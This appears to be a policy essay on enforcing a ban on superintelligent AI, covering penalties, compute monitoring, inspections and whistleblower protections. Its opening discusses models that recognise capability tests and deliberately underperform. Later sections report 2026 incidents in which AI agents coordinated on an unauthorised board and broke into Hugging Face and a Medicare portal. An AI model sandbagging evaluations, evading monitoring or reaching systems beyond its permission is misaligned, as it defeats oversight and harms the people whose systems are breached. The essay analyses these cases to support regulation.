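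An AI law could copy the defeat-device clause by forbidding developers to make a system perform worse in a capability evaluation than it does in ordinary use. Investigators would look for training data that taught the model to fail particular tests, or for software that recognised an evaluator's account. But a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and a clause that required intent would not cover this. The regulator would therefore also need the power to order new tests, as California's regulator did after the recall.

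### Personal liability and the threat of dissolution

Prison deters executives only if prosecutors can show what those executives knew. In the Volkswagen case, American courts sent an engineer to prison for 40 months and a manager for seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

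One remedy is for an AI law to require the head of each frontier developer to certify every year, after reasonable inquiries, that no project has violated the ban. An executive who signed without making those inquiries would find it hard to deny being reckless. American public companies already face a similar rule. Since 2002 their chief executives have had to certify the accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

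The threat to dissolve a company is less convincing, because officials might not carry it out. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money. It paid $1.9 billion and prosecutors suspended the charges. The following year the attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. A leading AI company that supplied the armed forces and thousands of businesses would have the same protection.

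Courts may also refuse to dissolve a firm. New York's attorney general tried to dissolve the National Rifle Association over its leaders' misuse of funds, but a judge dismissed that part of the case in 2022. He said the alleged wrongs had mainly hurt the association and its members, and were not the kind of public harm that justifies a "corporate death penalty". Building a superintelligence would be a much stronger case for dissolution. The idea that a charter is a privilege also has some political support. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Rhode Island Corporate Power Reset Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, describes a corporation's existence as a conditional grant from the state.

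By Becker's formula, a milder penalty can deter more than a harsher one if it is more credible. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could gain $10 billion by breaking the ban, with a 30% chance of conviction. If a court would dissolve the company after only one in 20 convictions, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 × $500 billion, or $7.5 billion, which is less than the gain. If officials would instead suspend its licence after 80% of convictions, at a cost to the company of $60 billion, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.8 × $60 billion, or $14.4 billion, which is more than the gain.

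A company that expected to be dissolved for any breach would have no reason to stop or confess after committing one. Penalties should therefore increase with the seriousness of the breach, and they should be much lower for a company that promptly reports a forbidden capability and shuts the system down.

Licence conditions are the most practical remedy, because officials can enforce them without a trial. Volkswagen stalled regulators for more than a year, but confessed soon after they refused to approve its next models. A department that controlled permission for an AI developer's next training run would have similar power. It could require complete training logs. It could also make a small developer buy insurance or deposit money in advance, since a start-up with $200 million in the bank cannot pay a $33 billion fine and the threat of one hardly deters it.

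### Moving the work abroad

The offshoring that Hernandez feared is already routine for profits. Aoyama notes that the Cayman Islands are among the ten largest destinations for Japanese portfolio investment, although their economy is far too small to use the money. A company can move profits by signing a few documents, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, somewhere to house them and a lot of electricity.

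But a team could stay in California and train its system in a rented data centre abroad. A ban limited to systems trained in America would not cover this, so the ban should also apply to people in the United States who direct, pay for or work on a project elsewhere. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 goes further, because a foreign company that does part of its business in Britain can be guilty of failing to prevent a bribe paid on its behalf anywhere in the world.

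An AI law could treat a subsidiary's training run as the parent's, much as Japan has since 1978 taxed some Japanese companies on the profits of subsidiaries they control in low-tax countries. The parent would find it hard to escape by leaving the United States if the law also barred it from selling its models there, since few developers could afford to lose the American market.

None of these rules would apply to a foreign company with no American staff, customers or investors, but the United States could still try to deny it chips. Sanders and Casar would make export controls and international agreements part of American policy. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect humanity from the dangers of AI. That would give governments a reason to pass their own bans,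 though a country that could make its own chips would have less to lose by refusing.

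## How a breach would be discovered, and the part of whistleblowers

Even a huge fine does little to deter a company from breaking a ban if the breach is unlikely to be discovered. Officials might learn of a breach from the developer, computing records, inspectors, someone the system has harmed, or an employee.

### Reports, records and inspectors

The easiest method for regulators is to make companies report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days of discovering them. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) includes among these incidents a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke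 it does not count. Honest companies can report only what they have noticed, and a company that is deliberately building a banned system will not report it, though hiding it would give prosecutors a second, simpler charge.

Computing records don't depend on the developer's honesty. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 AI chips draw roughly 14 megawatts, more power than 10,000 American homes. The chip supplier, the electricity company and the landlord all know such a site exists. Cloud companies, which rent out computers by the hour, also know how much each customer uses. A law could make them report large users, as American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. Developers could split a training run between suppliers to avoid being reported, as some depositors split their cash, so one authority would have to combine the records.

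Cloud providers' records show how much computing a customer bought, but not how the customer used it. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one. A small project is also hard to pick out. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs 1,000 chips for about 29 days, and many ordinary businesses rent that much.

Inspectors can ask what a run was for, read the logs and test the model, though a model's failure to show a banned capability in a test proves little. But they visit only the sites they know about. Evaluators who work inside a company every day might hear of a project before it appears in any document. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators this kind of daily access, and OpenAI promised to match it. Since both promises are voluntary, each company can still decide what the evaluators see.

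### What victims noticed in 2026

Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests because anyone could rent one of its cars and measure the exhaust. Outsiders can't test a model that an AI company keeps internal, so they usually notice only how it affects them.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face noticed quickly and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, even though METR later found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to MeriTalk (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services.

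The period for reporting an incident usually starts when a company discovers it. A 72-hour period would therefore have started on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. A law could shorten the delay by requiring victims to report too, and developers to search their logs whenever someone announces an unexplained attack.

The other incident took much longer to surface. An AI system accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. That delay of at least two months is long enough for a developer with 10,000 chips to finish two training runs of 10²⁵ operations.

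In both incidents a system had reached someone else's computers. If a model with a forbidden capability stays in the laboratory, there is no outside victim to complain, and the developer's own staff are the people most likely to know about it.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on how often insiders speak up comes from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004, kept only those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then searched the press and found about 800 articles on each case.

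In about 30% of the cases, the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. Other people exposed the remaining 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
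| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator | 7% |
| Shareholders' lawyers | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The employees' share may understate their role, because a journalist or short seller may have had a secret tip from someone inside. It may also be a poor guide to AI. Short sellers, analysts and shareholders exposed nearly a third of the frauds, but they mostly study accounts and share prices, where a secret AI project might leave little trace. If they missed breaches, a ban would depend more heavily on employees.

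Auditors are the closest equivalent to embedded evaluators, and half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way. An evaluator whom the developer pays and can dismiss would face the same pressure to stay quiet. The American bill's new department could remove that pressure by choosing the evaluators and paying them from an industry levy. A clear duty to look for breaches may also help. After a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%, though Enron's collapse had also frightened the profession by then.

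Among employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, left under pressure or lost much of their job. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect.

Tips are even more important in frauds that employees commit against their own employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of these frauds from 143 countries and territories, which the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about a quarter of all the frauds. Even so, the typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered.

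The members chose which cases to submit, so the figures do not describe all fraud. In these cases, the employer was the victim and generally wanted to know about the fraud. About a third of the whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel went first to their direct supervisor. If a company is breaking an AI ban, that supervisor may be one of the people responsible.

### The frauds that nobody finds

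*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the fall of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate the share of frauds that stay hidden, which a study of exposed frauds cannot show. Once Enron's problems became public in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors looked for similar frauds among them.

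The method assumes that, before the scandal, fraud was equally common among Andersen's clients and other large companies. Call that share F. Let d be the normal chance that someone detects a fraud, and s the chance under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies with an exposed fraud is then F × d in the ordinary group and F × s among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second gives

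(F × d) / (F × s) = d / s

Since s is at most 1, d is at most this ratio. For example, if frauds emerged at 2% of ordinary companies and 6% of Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be at most one in three.

The economists' best estimate from the real data is also one in three, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Other measures of misconduct gave rates as high as 52%. The companies settled these cases out of court, so nobody proved that they had intended to deceive.

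The one-in-three detection rate for corporate fraud may not apply to forbidden AI projects. A dozen developers are easier to watch than thousands of public companies, but public companies have to publish audited accounts every year. It is more useful to know that extra scrutiny roughly tripled the number of frauds discovered. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its own break-ins. An AI department that discovers one breach should promptly inspect every other developer.

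### Paying people to come forward

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Rewards are more often available in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. In the 2009 study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the economists allowed for other differences between industries, but the study was not an experiment.

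The rewards in health care come mainly from the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government (a *qui tam* suit). The case stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically gets 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. If a hospital overcharged the government by $10 million and had to pay $30 million, the nurse who reported it could receive $4.5 million to $9 million.

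Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblower suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year. The government has not collected all of the money because the total includes judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen (The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026)).

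A Florida judge ruled in 2024 that the Constitution did not allow private people to sue on the government's behalf in this way, because nobody had properly appointed them as federal officers. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) reports that an appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026, but sent the case back for the judge to consider other objections. Similar cases are before two more appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

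At the SEC, by contrast, people send in information and the agency's staff decide whether to act. If a case leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the people who helped share 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records awards of just over $60 million to 48 people. The total two years earlier was $600 million, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Awards in fiscal year 2026 had reached more than $88 million by August.

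The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett use an economic model to explore how *qui tam* suits might produce better information than tips to an agency. A lawsuit takes time and money, so people with weak evidence have a reason not to bring one.

Neither programme would pay someone just for exposing a forbidden AI system. The False Claims Act would apply only if the company had also cheated the government, perhaps by falsely certifying in a defence contract that it had no such system. The SEC would pay only if the company had broken securities law, for instance by lying to investors about the project. Congress would have to create a separate reward for reporting breaches of the ban.

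A percentage of the money collected would be a poor basis for that reward. The SEC describes a whistleblower who saved its investigators much time but received no payment, because the agency had not collected any money when it made its decision. If the government dissolved an AI company and destroyed its most valuable model, there might be little money left to share. A fixed sum from public funds would be more dependable, but it would have to be large, since a senior researcher may own millions of dollars' worth of shares in the company they report.

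### Protection for AI employees

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms. In June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* describes SB 53 as a response to such complaints.

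SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Under the text published by FindLaw, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the state's AI transparency law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2026)). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

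Critics say the law protects too few people because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes that this leaves out thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers and board members. It also says employees are protected only if a problem has already hurt someone or threatens a disaster large enough to meet the statute's threshold. This overlooks the second ground for protection, which covers any violation of the transparency law.

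An older California law would matter more if Congress passed a ban. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including federal law. An accountant or a data-centre technician in California could therefore report a suspected breach of a federal ban and be protected, even though SB 53 does not cover them.

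The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and board members as well as employees. If someone suffers after making a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Directive has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act. But the AI Act does not ban superintelligence, and most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where the Directive would do little to stop an American employer from dismissing them.

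The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Under the bill, workers could report AI dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and anyone fired for doing so could get the job back with double the lost pay. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill that Representative Jay Obernolte's office published in June 2026, also covers whistleblower protection.

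The sponsors' published accounts of the American superintelligence ban describe monitoring, an advisory board and heavy penalties, but no protection or reward for the employees who would be its best source of evidence. The sponsors could easily add both. In Britain, ControlAI's bill could rely on existing law, which protects workers who reasonably believe that they are reporting a crime and that the report is in the public interest. Parliament would still need to name an official body to receive the reports.

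### An engineer with an ambiguous result

Most of these laws protect people who reasonably believe that someone has broken the law, so the wording of a ban affects who can safely report a breach. The American bill would forbid systems able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests a new model on a set of research projects that normally takes her team 30 days. With the model's help, they finish in 12 days, 2.5 times as fast. She repeats the test on other projects that would also normally take 30 days, and the team finishes in 25, only 1.2 times as fast. She thinks the company has built a forbidden system. Her manager points to the second test and tells her to keep working.

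She would probably be protected if she reported it, because she doesn't have to be right. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), an English appeal court held that a lecturer could be protected even if the conduct he reported was not the crime he thought it was, as long as his belief was reasonable. The US Supreme Court set a limit in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), rejecting a retaliation claim because no reasonable person could have believed that the single remark the employee complained about broke the law. An engineer could reasonably apply a word as vague as "greatly" to a result of 2.5.

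The statute sets no numerical threshold for deciding whether a model is illegal, so an official who receives a whistleblower's report would have to repeat the tests, ask experts what "greatly" means and listen to the company's own experts. The Institute for Law & AI warns that California's agencies already need more expertise to judge reports about catastrophic risk. *Qui tam* suits might filter out weak reports less well here, because lawyers could not easily predict which cases would succeed.

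Suppose instead that the law forbade any model that at least doubled the speed of research in two separate runs of a named test. Her results would show no breach, and an official could close the case in an afternoon. But if she knew the rule and reported the model anyway, she could hardly claim she reasonably believed the company had broken it. The company might lawfully dismiss her, even if the first result mattered more.

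The extra work under the vaguer law may be affordable. In a hypothetical case, the vaguer law brings in 300 reports a year, three of which reveal a dangerous project, while the exact law brings in 20, two of which do. If each report takes an investigator two weeks, the vaguer law requires about 13 investigators and the exact one fewer than one. The salaries of a dozen more investigators are a small price for finding one more dangerous project a year, provided that the useful reports don't wait months behind the others.

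Legislators could also protect the engineer without making her interpret the ban. They could list facts that anyone may report, such as a training run above the compute threshold, a sudden jump in a test score or an order to hide a result. She would then need to show only that she had reasonable grounds to believe the fact. The protection should also cover handing over evidence of a listed fact. Federal trade-secret law lets people give confidential documents to the government, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, so a company could argue that a worrying test score was not enough to justify suspecting a violation.
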